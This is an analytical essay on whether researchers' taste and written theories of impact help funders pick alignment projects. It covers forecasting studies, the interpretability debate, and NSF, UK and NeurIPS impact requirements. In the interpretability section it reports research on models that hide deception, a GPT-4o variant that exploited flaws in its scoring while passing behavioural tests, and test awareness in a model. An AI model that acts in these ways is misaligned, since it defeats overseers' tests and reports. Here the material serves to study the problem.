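A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but experts who make long-term political forecasts do not. In a study that lasted well over a decade, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that these experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They also warned against relying on an expert's confidence, because intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that don't. Nanda similarly writes in *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* that insufficient scepticism "just feels like doing research".

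Choosing the next experiment on a language model comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Many experiments produce results within days, and a researcher who runs two a week sees about 300 results in three years. She can learn, for example, which kinds of striking effect tend to vanish when she adds a control. A bug can still produce the result she hoped for, and what she learned on one generation of models may not hold for the next, but she has far more chances to correct herself than a political forecaster does.

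Choosing an agenda for reducing catastrophic risk satisfies neither condition. If it takes five years to find out how well an agenda works, a researcher will see the results of about six agendas in a thirty-year career. She can learn from those results how each agenda performed as science, but not whether it prevented a disaster involving systems that nobody has built. She also cannot assume that whatever made an agenda succeed in the past will matter for those systems.

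The feedback a researcher does get could make her judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. A famous researcher with a hunch about an agenda can likewise attract students, money and citations to it, then take the resulting papers as proof that she was right.

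Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Her success at the first task can make her overconfident about the second. An alignment researcher who is excellent at judging experiments could easily become overconfident about her judgment of research agendas, and a funder who has watched her be right about experiments for years could just as easily trust that judgment too much.

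### Experts against a coin

AI researchers' ability to predict results can be measured. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, where the better one succeeds more often. They recruited 25 experts in language processing, assigned five to each of five topics, and had them judge 45 pairs.

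The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would be. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when Wen and colleagues kept only the expert who had done best on each topic, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same test, which inflates the figure. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence of shared knowledge, because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority, and five people guessing at random would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

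The experts worked under difficult conditions, spending about nine minutes on each prediction and relying on short descriptions of other people's ideas. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They also had to write a rationale for every prediction, so the study measures judgement accompanied by reasons, not the judgement without stated reasons that defenders of taste have in mind. If Wilson and Schooler are right, writing the rationales could have lowered the experts' scores.

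Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, seven more pairs than the experts' majority vote, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The descriptions therefore seem to contain cues to which idea will win. The experts may have failed because nobody gets to guess thousands of outcomes and learn the answers promptly, which is the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. Kahneman and Klein also noted that statistical methods often beat people when cues are weak, because the methods apply the cues consistently.

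When Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before predicting, its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when it learned to predict the outcome directly. They suspected that the model had learned from poor reasoning, because it had generated its own training examples when its predictions were barely better than chance. The result resembles that of the jam study, but it is weak evidence about people.

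The system scored 63.6% on 33 pairs that included unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result needs a larger test.

### Ideas before and after the work

The unpublished ideas came from a project led by Chenglei Si, who also worked on the prediction study. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and his colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before anyone tried them, and reviewers scored the finished projects afterwards.

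The scores of the language model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. For expected effectiveness, the model's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas, 6.00 to 4.83, but ended up lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

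This experiment tested whether reviewers could judge other people's written plans, not whether researchers have good hunches about their own. It suggests that reviewers can be badly wrong about a plan that reads well, especially one from a language model. The human ideas kept nearly the same average score for effectiveness, but some could have risen while others fell, so the average doesn't show that reviewers knew which ones would work. The final scores were also opinions, though reviewers had seen experimental results by then.

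### Newer tests, mostly of machines

By 2026 most researchers testing taste wanted to know whether AI systems have it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they test only the last two. Each of their eight tasks sets a fixed problem, such as choosing data for training a language model. The human or AI being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip.

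Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The best of the 20 models they tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Participants only had to say what experiment to run, without justifying it to anyone first, and they soon saw whether it had worked.

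*TasteVal* is a good test of taste under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein recommend, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and have quick feedback. They also kept only tasks on which an expert could do far better than a naive solution, so the benchmark can't show how often expert taste helps in research generally. And because everyone received the same problem, it doesn't measure who would have picked a better problem.

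*rTaste* (2026) is the most direct test of whether researchers know more than they write down, though its researchers are AI agents. The agents proposed small experiments, recorded in advance what result would count, and estimated how likely that result was. A model acting as an outside reader made its own forecasts after seeing only the original paper and the written proposals. The study compared the two sets of forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

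The agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than the reader's. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. The agents' score of 0.192 was better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such events occurred, but worse than the 0.179 for the average forecast of six outside judges. So the agents' forecasts reflected some knowledge of their experiments, but apparently little that a reader couldn't get from the written text. A human who has spent ten years in a laboratory may have much more knowledge that she can't write down, so the same comparison would be worth running with people.

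Two other recent projects define a good idea in different ways. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models much smaller than GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a public leaderboard. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) has models and human panels sort research pitches into four tiers based on the standing of journals. Someone could do very well at the first task by knowing what raises benchmark scores, and at the second by knowing what prestigious journals publish. With either skill alone, a funder could not tell whether a project will reduce the risk from advanced AI.

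### Which hunches a funder should accept

The evidence for research taste is strongest for choosing and interpreting experiments when results arrive quickly. But much of that support comes from Kahneman and Klein's general account, because the recent tests are more informative about machines than about how good experienced researchers are. The evidence probably justifies letting a researcher run a small experiment on a hunch, especially if explaining the hunch would take longer than testing it.

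The argument from taste is weaker for choosing a project that will take several months. Experts in the study by Wen and colleagues couldn't tell which of two methods would perform better, although they may do better on their own problems, which they know more about. To test this, someone could ask researchers for the probability that each of their planned projects will reach a stated result, and have a random half of the researchers write down their reasons first. If those who didn't write down reasons made better forecasts, the argument from taste would have the direct support it now lacks.

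None of the tests supports trusting an unexplained hunch about which agenda will prevent a catastrophe, so a funder who asks for the reasoning behind an agenda is unlikely to be discarding reliable knowledge. But the reviewer who reads that reasoning also has to make a long-term forecast without quick feedback, and having the reasoning in writing doesn't make her judgement more trustworthy. She mainly gains a set of claims that other people can check and criticize.

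## Whether a written theory of impact tells a reviewer anything

A written theory of impact gives a reviewer claims to check. The reviewer may also take a good theory as a sign of a good project, but that is reasonable only if it is hard to write a good theory for a useless project. Critics doubt that it is, because a clever researcher can justify almost anything they already want to work on.

A person *rationalizes* when she settles on a conclusion first and then collects reasons that have no effect on it, even if those reasons are all true. A researcher who starts with a hunch that her project matters isn't rationalizing if she would drop it on learning that it doesn't.

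Researchers can find a use for finished work without rationalizing, as long as they are willing to say so if they find none. Interpretability researchers found a use for grokking only after its discovery, and nobody had to pretend that this use was the original motive. It would have been rationalization if they had decided to report a safety benefit whatever they found. A reviewer may not be able to tell the difference from an application, because an honest researcher and a rationalizing one could write the same paragraph.

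### Two boxes and a diamond

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, illustrated the problem with a story about two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes, and only then writes her estimate at the bottom, an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B.

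The inquirer's estimate is evidence about the diamond because she would have written a different number if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion is evidence only about who paid more. Nothing he adds above it afterward can change the chance that he is right.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". If he had written a theory of impact the next day, a reviewer would have learned mostly about his training from the fact that it existed.

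Yudkowsky meant the story as a caution about one's own thinking, and warned readers not to dismiss opponents by calling them clever arguers. His comment under *The Bottom Line* is more useful to a reviewer. It says that people who read someone else's arguments need to know whether they are seeing a biased sample. A biased applicant's reasons can still be true, just as the blue stamp in the story really is on box B. A reviewer can learn from those reasons if she can check them and find out what the applicant omitted.

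### Nineteen theories for one activity

In 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of 19 arguments he had heard for why mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk. He wrote it in one to three hours and said that some entries overlapped. One entry was just the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding how these systems work. Segerie answered the list item by item in August 2023. Parts of both documents have aged badly.

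One of Nanda's theories of impact was that interpretability could uncover something like scientific laws, which would help people predict what future models will do. His example was induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. They form suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie objected that researchers had discovered the sudden gain by testing the model's behaviour, and had used interpretability only to find which components appeared at the same time. He thought interpretability mostly explained surprises afterwards, as with grokking.

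A reader replied that nobody expected current tools to predict the future, but that a much deeper understanding might. This makes the theory hard to refute with results from current tools, and leaves a funder little basis for judging it. When Segerie reviewed his post more than a year later, he still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted future systems.

Nanda also hoped that researchers could detect deception without understanding a whole model, perhaps by looking at random parts of it. Segerie didn't see how reverse-engineering a random circuit would help. He added that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while researchers inspect it, and that if a company did catch a model deceiving people, it would probably do so by prompting it. Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard the task is, replied that the other methods looked even harder.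 A model need not write its deception down, and training it not to might only teach it to hide better. Hubinger also suggested a theory of impact he thought Segerie had missed: people would probably need interpretability to build good safety evaluations.

Hubinger's suggestion has held up well. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to repair a behavioural test by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. In 2025, a commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that Segerie's pessimism about detecting deception was out of date. The commenter pointed to OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, which included a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Both this version and the original scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, but the "toxic persona" feature was more active in the version that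 cheated. The behavioural test missed this warning sign, though the sign doesn't prove that the model was deceiving anyone. Segerie's revised position was that auditing a model for deception was still much simpler without interpretability.

Another of Nanda's theories was that developers could audit a finished model and release it only if it passed. In the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah argued that if the model is safe, the audit changes nothing, and if it is dangerous, its developer holds it back and somebody else destroys the world instead. The audit could still delay this, but that would help only if people were unsure about the risk, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra time was enough to prevent the disaster. Another reader suggested that every major lab might adopt the tools, or that a lab with a large lead could use the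 time to fix its model, and Shah agreed that this was plausible. A year after his first comment, he added that he had undersold auditing, because developers who know that a rival audits its models deeply may feel less need to race. That claim is about how companies respond to each other, so no experiment on a neural network could test it.

### Robustness or a search for reasons

A long list of theories of impact could mean that an activity would be useful in many different futures. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* takes roughly this view, arguing that the strongest case for the field would cover many routes to impact instead of one plausible story.

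Having many theories of impact helps less if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of Nanda's 19 theories has a 5% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. But many of them require researchers to understand large models much better than they do now. If there is only a 20% chance of that, and no theory works without it, the chance that at least one works is at most 20%, however many theories are added. Segerie raised a similar problem with the theory that Nanda's discussion group had rated highest, that interpretability would speed up the rest of alignment research. He accepted it on condition that the other theories succeeded, and he thought almost none of them would.

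The length of a list also depends on how hard people look. For a fair comparison, equally clever people would spend three hours finding theories of impact for something they think is useless for safety, such as making image generators faster. If they found 15, Nanda's list of 19 would be unimpressive.

Still, Nanda wanted to clarify his own thinking and doesn't seem to have been trying to win an argument. He asked the group to rate each theory out of ten and reported where people disagreed. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a similar exercise at a 2023 workshop, where many attendees were already excited about the field and the organizer wanted to help them work out what they were aiming for and why. Such exercises can help somebody choose a better interpretability project. But the ratings compared reasons for doing interpretability with each other, so they couldn't show whether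 the participants should have been doing something else.

Segerie objected to six of the theories of impact for interpretability because he thought it was "not the most direct way" to the goal. For example, he thought that people who want AI developers to cooperate should work on governance. An activity that is only the second-best route to each of six goals could still be the best single choice, though Segerie thought it better to pursue each goal separately.

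A critic can also choose his conclusion before his arguments, and Segerie admitted that he had tended to make his claims too strong. However, he later reviewed them section by section and gave rough probabilities that he had been right. He concluded that he had been wrong to think useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish, and too confident about the limits of sparse autoencoders. He still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Someone only defending a fixed conclusion would have had little reason to point out his own mistakes.

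### What a plausible story is worth

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a plausible story is enough to answer a blanket criticism. One plausible route to impact refutes the claim that interpretability could not possibly help. But a funder needs to know how much more likely a project is to be useful given that the applicant has a plausible story.

Consider an invented example in which 20 of 100 proposed projects would be useful. Suppose that 95% of the useful projects and 85% of the useless ones can supply a plausible story. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a project with a plausible story is useful is

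(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 22%.

The reviewer started at 20%, so she has learned almost nothing. The 85% is a guess, but some academics have admitted to embellishing their impact claims, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has said that most researchers have a story that justifies their work.

A missing story is more informative. Only 1 of the 13 projects without one is useful, so the probability that a project is useful falls to about 8%. A funder who refuses all 13 avoids 12 useless projects and loses 1 useful one. Ngo could reply that the lost project may be worth more than the other 19 useful ones combined, and the calculation doesn't rule that out.

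Suppose the funder also asks each applicant to name a result that would end the project and a date by which they will know. The researcher with the probe could promise to stop if, after three months, the probe catches no more deception than simply reading the model's answers does. Suppose 70% of useful projects and 35% of useless ones can name such a result, and that among those that do, 80% of the useful ones and 30% of the useless ones pass the test.

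| What the reviewer knows | Useful projects | Useless projects | Chance that a project is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| It has a plausible story | 19 | 68 | 22% |
| It has no plausible story | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| It names a result that would end it | 14 | 28 | 33% |
| It names one and passes the test | 11.2 | 8.4 | 57% |
| It names one and fails the test | 2.8 | 19.6 | 12.5% |

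Most of the evidence comes from the test. Passing it would raise the probability that a project is useful from 20% to 40%, even if useless projects could name a stopping result as often as useful ones. The applicant's bias can't change what the probe catches, so the result depends on the world, just as the curious inquirer's estimate depends on the boxes.

Requiring applicants to name a result that would make them stop has more drawbacks than asking for a story. In the example, applicants with 6 of the 20 useful projects can't name one, and work on agent foundations would probably be among those 6. An applicant can also choose a test that she is sure to pass, but useless projects will pass that test too, so someone else should help set the threshold. And a short experiment tests only the early steps of a theory.

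### Weak links on paper

Defenders of impact requirements can reply that the calculation considers only whether a story exists, whereas a good reviewer reads the story itself. Even a biased author has to write down the steps, which lets other people find the weak one. Shah could identify what the auditing theory left out because Nanda had written the theory down. The person who chose Nanda's list as a featured post had long felt vaguely that interpretability should help, but had a "surprisingly hard time" spelling out how.

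There is good reason to ask researchers for their reasoning, though finding a weak step in it doesn't make anyone abandon a project. Ngo called Segerie's approach the wrong type of reasoning for novel research, and thought alignment researchers focused too much on working backwards from a desired outcome. Segerie replied that this argument proved too much, because the only way to tell whether a direction is promising is to examine its particular difficulties. Shah thought it would be very hard to predict which new techniques interpretability would make possible, but he wanted researchers to try practical tasks because they fail at them if they don't really understand the model. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

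Segerie also wrote in 2023 that he saw no way to succeed at reverse-engineering whole models. Nanda's team gave up that goal about two years later. The written criticism may have contributed to that decision, but the team's published reasons were mostly experimental results.

### When a model can write the story

Language models have made plausible stories much easier to write. A finished research plan for MATS used to show that the scholar had been willing to spend most of a day on it, but a model can now draft one in minutes. If this raises the share of useless projects with a plausible story from 85% to 95%, the same as for useful projects, then the chance that a project with a plausible story is useful falls from the example's 22% back to 20%, and a missing story no longer counts against an applicant. Polished writing can also mislead reviewers, as Si's experiment with a language model's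 research ideas suggested.

Now that language models can write fluent prose, a good researcher who writes poor English is less likely to lose a grant because of it, and a reviewer can ask a model to look for missing steps in a theory of impact. But running the experiment still takes work, so funders will probably have to rely more on early results and less on essays. They can also interview applicants and ask what they would do if the first experiment failed.

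## What happened when science funders required impact statements

The example of 100 proposals used invented rates because funders of alignment research have published little about how applicants' theories of impact compare with what their projects later achieved. Public science funders have much longer experience with similar rules. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has asked applicants about the wider benefits of their research since 1997, and Britain's research councils did so for about a decade. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked everyone who submitted a paper a related question.

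A good deal is known about what people had to write, how reviewers handled it and how applicants responded, but much less about whether the research got better or did more good. None of the studies discussed here compared research done under a requirement with similar research done without one.

### Broader Impacts at the National Science Foundation

NSF reviewers had one criterion in 1951, five in 1967 and eleven in 1974, according to the timeline in *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) by the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. In 1997, after a joint task force, the board and NSF settled on two criteria, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts.

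Intellectual Merit is a project's potential to advance knowledge. Broader Impacts is its potential to "benefit society and contribute to the achievement of specific, desired societal outcomes", in the wording the board's former chair Daniel Reed gives in HPCDan's *Merit Review* (2025). NSF requires reviewers to give both criteria full consideration and considers neither sufficient by itself, but its rules don't set their relative weights.

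A mathematician who studies prime numbers could answer the second question by promising to train two doctoral students, offering to run a workshop for schoolteachers, or explaining how her theorems might lead to better ciphers. Only the last answer resembles a theory of impact. The other two describe activities alongside the research that would be just as useful if no one ever used her theorems.

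The 1997 wording encouraged this variety by giving eight examples, including the benefits of the findings to society and the promotion of teaching and training. When NSF later tried to move away from the examples and let researchers decide for themselves what to offer, Richards reported in *Merit Review Under Review* that the examples had come to define the criterion. Applicants had evidently treated them as the only acceptable answers.

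Meanwhile Congress had written a list of its own. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, says that NSF "shall apply a broader impacts review criterion" to show how projects support certain goals, as the U.S. Code's *Broader Impacts Review Criterion* records. PolicyRisk's *Broader Impacts Review Criterion* summarizes the seven goals:

- economic competitiveness
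- health and welfare
- national defence
- partnerships between universities and industry
- a science and engineering workforce that can compete globally
- public understanding of science
- greater participation by women and underrepresented groups.

The list is so broad that almost any project can support at least one goal, but NSF doesn't always give the goals equal weight. According to ARIS's *How is my research relevant to society?*, NSF told applicants in April 2025 to prioritize the first six, the same month it cancelled many existing grants.

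### What applicants wrote and how reviewers read it

NSF has long known that many researchers don't understand its Broader Impacts criterion. It acknowledged this in an archived letter, *Broader Impacts Review Criterion*, while noting that most understood Intellectual Merit.

Melanie Roberts (2009), in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research*, tested whether researchers who claimed a benefit to society also planned to bring it about. She read the abstracts of funded projects and looked for plans to share the results with people outside science who might use them. The roughly 43% of researchers who mentioned potential benefits to society were no more likely to plan this than those who mentioned only benefits to science.

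If the argument about rationalization is right, we would expect researchers to make claims that are easy to make and commit them to nothing. But an abstract is a short public summary, so some of these researchers may have described their plans in the full proposal. Roberts also studied what they proposed, not what they did afterwards. Her result is good evidence that reviewers funded proposals whose abstracts claimed social benefits without explaining how anyone would receive them, but weaker evidence that nobody received them.

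Reviewers may also be unwilling to judge impact. J. Britt Holbrook and Steven Hrotic (2013), in *Blue Skies, Impacts, and Peer Review*, surveyed scientists about using peer reviewers to judge the value of research to society. Their results suggested that scientists resist this more because they don't want to do it than because they feel unable to. If so, clearer instructions will only partly help.

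### The National Science Board's 2025 review

In 2022 the board set up a commission to re-examine how NSF chooses projects. The resulting report, which appeared on 17 December 2025, was the first review of the criteria since 2011, as Seger (2026), in *National Science Board Commission Issues Report on NSF Merit Review Practices*, noted. The commission surveyed NSF staff and found that the two criteria were far from equal in practice. The National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations* gives these figures:

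| Question to NSF staff | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which criterion do you weigh more heavily? | Intellectual Merit 61%, both equally 34%, Broader Impacts 5% |
| Is it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit? | Yes, 96% |
| Is it clear how to assess Broader Impacts? | Yes, 53% |

The National Science Board's briefing slides give two sample sizes, apparently 204 for the weighting question and 232 for the clarity question, so only about ten people said they gave more weight to Broader Impacts. The respondents were NSF employees, so the survey doesn't show how outside reviewers weigh the criteria, and staff may not describe their own decisions accurately.

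The commission treated the low weight as a problem. ASTC, an association of science museums, agreed, and called for separate scores and for treating Broader Impacts as an equal criterion. But reviewers who aren't sure how to assess a criterion are right to give it less weight. If NSF made the two criteria equal before reviewers knew how to judge Broader Impacts, it would give noisy scores more influence.

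An invented example shows how a lightly weighted impact criterion can have little effect, good or bad. Suppose that reviewers score proposals on merit and on impact, that the two scores are independent and normally distributed, and that a funder accepts the top quarter. If the funder ranks proposals by merit alone, the winners average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on merit and score average on impact. If merit gets 80% of the weight and impact 20%, the winners' merit score falls only slightly, to 1.23, and their impact score rises to 0.31. But if the impact score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the benefit society eventually receives, the gain in real benefit is about 0.09 standard deviations, which only a very large study could detect.

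NSF's Broader Impacts criterion could therefore have done some good for nearly thirty years without anyone being able to show it. By the same reasoning, it probably hasn't kept the agency from funding much excellent basic research.

### What NSF has adopted since

According to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), the commission kept both criteria but recommended renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits" to make it clearer. A new name alone won't help reviewers compare a teachers' workshop with a possible cipher. The commission also recommended refining the definitions, and the board's slides mention consistent measures for tracking outcomes. Those measures could matter more than the name, because people could use them to check what applicants promised against what happened.

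NSF had already begun changing its procedures for other reasons. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo, cited a smaller workforce and a backlog left by a government shutdown. The new rules cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional. They also limited the panel summary for an unsuccessful applicant to between three and five sentences, which is unlikely to be enough to explain what was wrong with an impact statement. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* pointed out that the board, by contrast, wanted more detail, particularly about Broader Impacts.

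The board had planned to spend 2026 working with NSF to carry out its recommendations. In April it was still presenting the new name as a recommendation. Later that month the White House dismissed all 22 of its members (Los Angeles Times, *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board*, 2026). The White House attributed the dismissals to constitutional doubts about the board's powers (NPR, *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack*, 2026).

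In September, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's vacant directorship, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that some calls would let researchers follow their curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". Others would pursue goals that NSF had chosen. This would separate the two kinds of research instead of asking every applicant to justify their work in both ways. Stone did not say that NSF would drop Broader Impacts from the first kind, and the agency couldn't easily do so while the 2010 statute remains in force.

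NSF was still consulting on a replacement for its rulebook in late November. The revised draft reaffirmed the established review process, according to FASEB's *NSF GFA Revision Comments* (2026). NSF does not appear to have adopted the name "Societal Benefits". The statute uses the old name, which may be why the board recommended only that NSF "pursue" the change.

### Pathways to Impact in Britain

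Britain's research councils began asking for impact plans in 2009 and soon renamed them Pathways to Impact. Applicants had up to two pages to say who might benefit from their research and what they would do to make that more likely, and they could ask for money for those activities. After an outcry from scientists who feared for basic research, the councils stressed that they weren't asking anyone to predict the impact, and that applicants who expected none outside their field could explain why.

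Asking researchers what they planned to do to create impact was more sensible than asking them to forecast it. Someone can check whether a chemist held the meeting with manufacturers that she promised, even if nobody can know beforehand whether they will use her catalyst. But the meeting might not benefit anyone.

Practice varied among the councils, but they generally gave the impact plan less weight than scientific quality when choosing which proposals to fund. They also required an acceptable plan before a grant could start. Applicants with a weak plan were therefore more likely to have to rewrite the two-page document than to lose the funding.

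Even so, applicants exaggerated. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or Integrity in the Marketization of Research Impact?*, drew on interviews with about 50 academics at two research universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where applicants also had to describe the benefits of their work. Many described impact statements as embellished or made up, which Chubb and Watermeyer called "impact sensationalism". The academics felt they had to promise more than they believed to be competitive, and some were uncomfortable about it.

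The interviews are better evidence of why academics exaggerated than of how common exaggeration was. Two universities can't represent two countries, and an academic who says that everyone embellishes is partly guessing about other people. By "embellishes" she may mean anything from adding an optimistic adjective to lying. But academics had little reason to invent a story that made them look dishonest, and their explanation applies wherever people compete by making claims that nobody will check, because one applicant who exaggerates puts pressure on others to do the same.

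The interviews also don't show that the exaggerated projects were bad. If everyone inflates their claims by the same amount, reviewers can still rank the projects correctly. Exaggeration does harm when some researchers do it more than others, because the statement then gives them an advantage over scrupulous researchers.

UK Research and Innovation, which had taken over the councils, announced in January 2020 that from 1 March applicants would no longer need to submit Pathways to Impact plans. It said researchers should consider impact throughout an application rather than in a separate document. The government presented the change as a cut in bureaucracy. Neither said that the plans had damaged research or offered evidence that they had produced benefits worth keeping. The decision therefore gives critics of impact requirements little support, except on paperwork.

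Britain still asks about impact in the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine universities' funding. Departments submit case studies of benefits that their past research has produced. In 2015 King's College London and the company Digital Science analysed 6,679 case studies from the first round and found more than 3,700 distinct routes from research to impact. This variety supports Polanyi's view that a planner couldn't have listed the routes beforehand. But universities chose which cases to submit, so the collection, like Hindsight and TRACES, can't show how often any kind of research produces benefits.

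Researchers could in principle run a better test by comparing grants awarded shortly before and after the councils dropped the plans in 2020, and counting how many led to patents, policies or partnerships outside universities. But the pandemic began in the same month and disrupted so much research that the comparison would be hard to interpret.

### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

NeurIPS is a machine learning conference and does not fund research, but publishing there can make a researcher's career. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society, good and bad. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no such consequences.

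The organizers said they would not reject a paper solely for a poor statement. Reviewers checked whether each statement was adequate, and they could separately refer a paper for ethical review, which led to a handful of rejections. Authors therefore had to include a statement but gained almost nothing by writing a good one.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements. These covered privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as technical matters such as efficiency and robustness. They varied widely in how specific they were, how certain they sounded, and whether they suggested a way to prevent the harms they mentioned.

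In *AI Ethics Statements*, Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the impact statements from the roughly 1,900 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. They found that engagement was very uneven and that researchers tended to write more readily about benefits than harms. They concluded that requiring impact statements calls for better incentives, clearer expectations and guidance, and more open discussion of the answers.

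In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors had to say whether they had discussed their work's limitations and potential negative effects on society, and answer questions about data and reproducibility. The checklist takes less effort and makes omissions easier to see, but it also makes it easier to avoid giving a thoughtful answer, because an author can tick a box and write one sentence.

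Studies of the statements can show what authors were willing to write, but not whether writing it changed their minds. The rule could also achieve less because authors wrote the statements after doing the research. An author describing the dangers of a face recognition method, for example, had already built it, so her statement could influence only how she released it and what she worked on next. Neither study followed authors into their next project.

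### Evidence that a requirement changed research

The best evidence for supporters comes from a smaller scheme at Stanford University, where researchers had to address impact before their work began. Applicants to a large AI grant programme couldn't receive their money until they had described their project's risks to society and committed to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read each statement and discussed it with the applicants. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the scheme's first year.

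Of the researchers who responded, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through it again. These results are more encouraging than anything from NSF or NeurIPS because the applicants could still change their plans, received a reply from someone who had read their statement, and had less reason to exaggerate, since the panel was not ranking them against each other.

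Bernstein and colleagues' study was small and relied on what researchers at one university said about themselves. Those researchers may have wanted to please colleagues who controlled access to their grants. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the redesigned projects caused less harm. The process also covered risks, and people may be more candid about how a project could go wrong when they won't lose the grant for admitting it.

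Supporters of Broader Impacts usually argue from principle. Reed endorses Vannevar Bush's case for the free play of free intellects, but says the public pays for research to benefit from it, and that scientists can no longer just ask people to trust that good things will happen. Arthur Lupia, then a senior official at NSF, added a practical argument in a 2021 letter. Social Science Space's *NSF Letter Frames Concept of Broader Impact* (2021) quotes his request for "forthright, feasible, and (where possible) verifiable plans", which he thought would help citizens see why research matters to them.

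An impact statement can explain to taxpayers what they are paying for, or prompt a scientist to offer a workshop she would not otherwise have thought of. These are good reasons for a public agency to ask about impact even if the answers don't help it choose better projects. A private funder that answers only to a few donors gains less from the explanation.

### How far the cases transfer to alignment

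NSF and the British councils asked about a benefit added to the main purpose of the research, which was knowledge. A funder of alignment research who asks for a theory of impact is asking about the main purpose. If a physicist's claim about future batteries turns out to be wrong, NSF has still paid for some physics, but a funder who relies on a wrong theory of impact may have paid for a good alignment paper that does nothing to reduce the risk from AI. Alignment funders would therefore lose more by dropping the question than UK Research and Innovation did.

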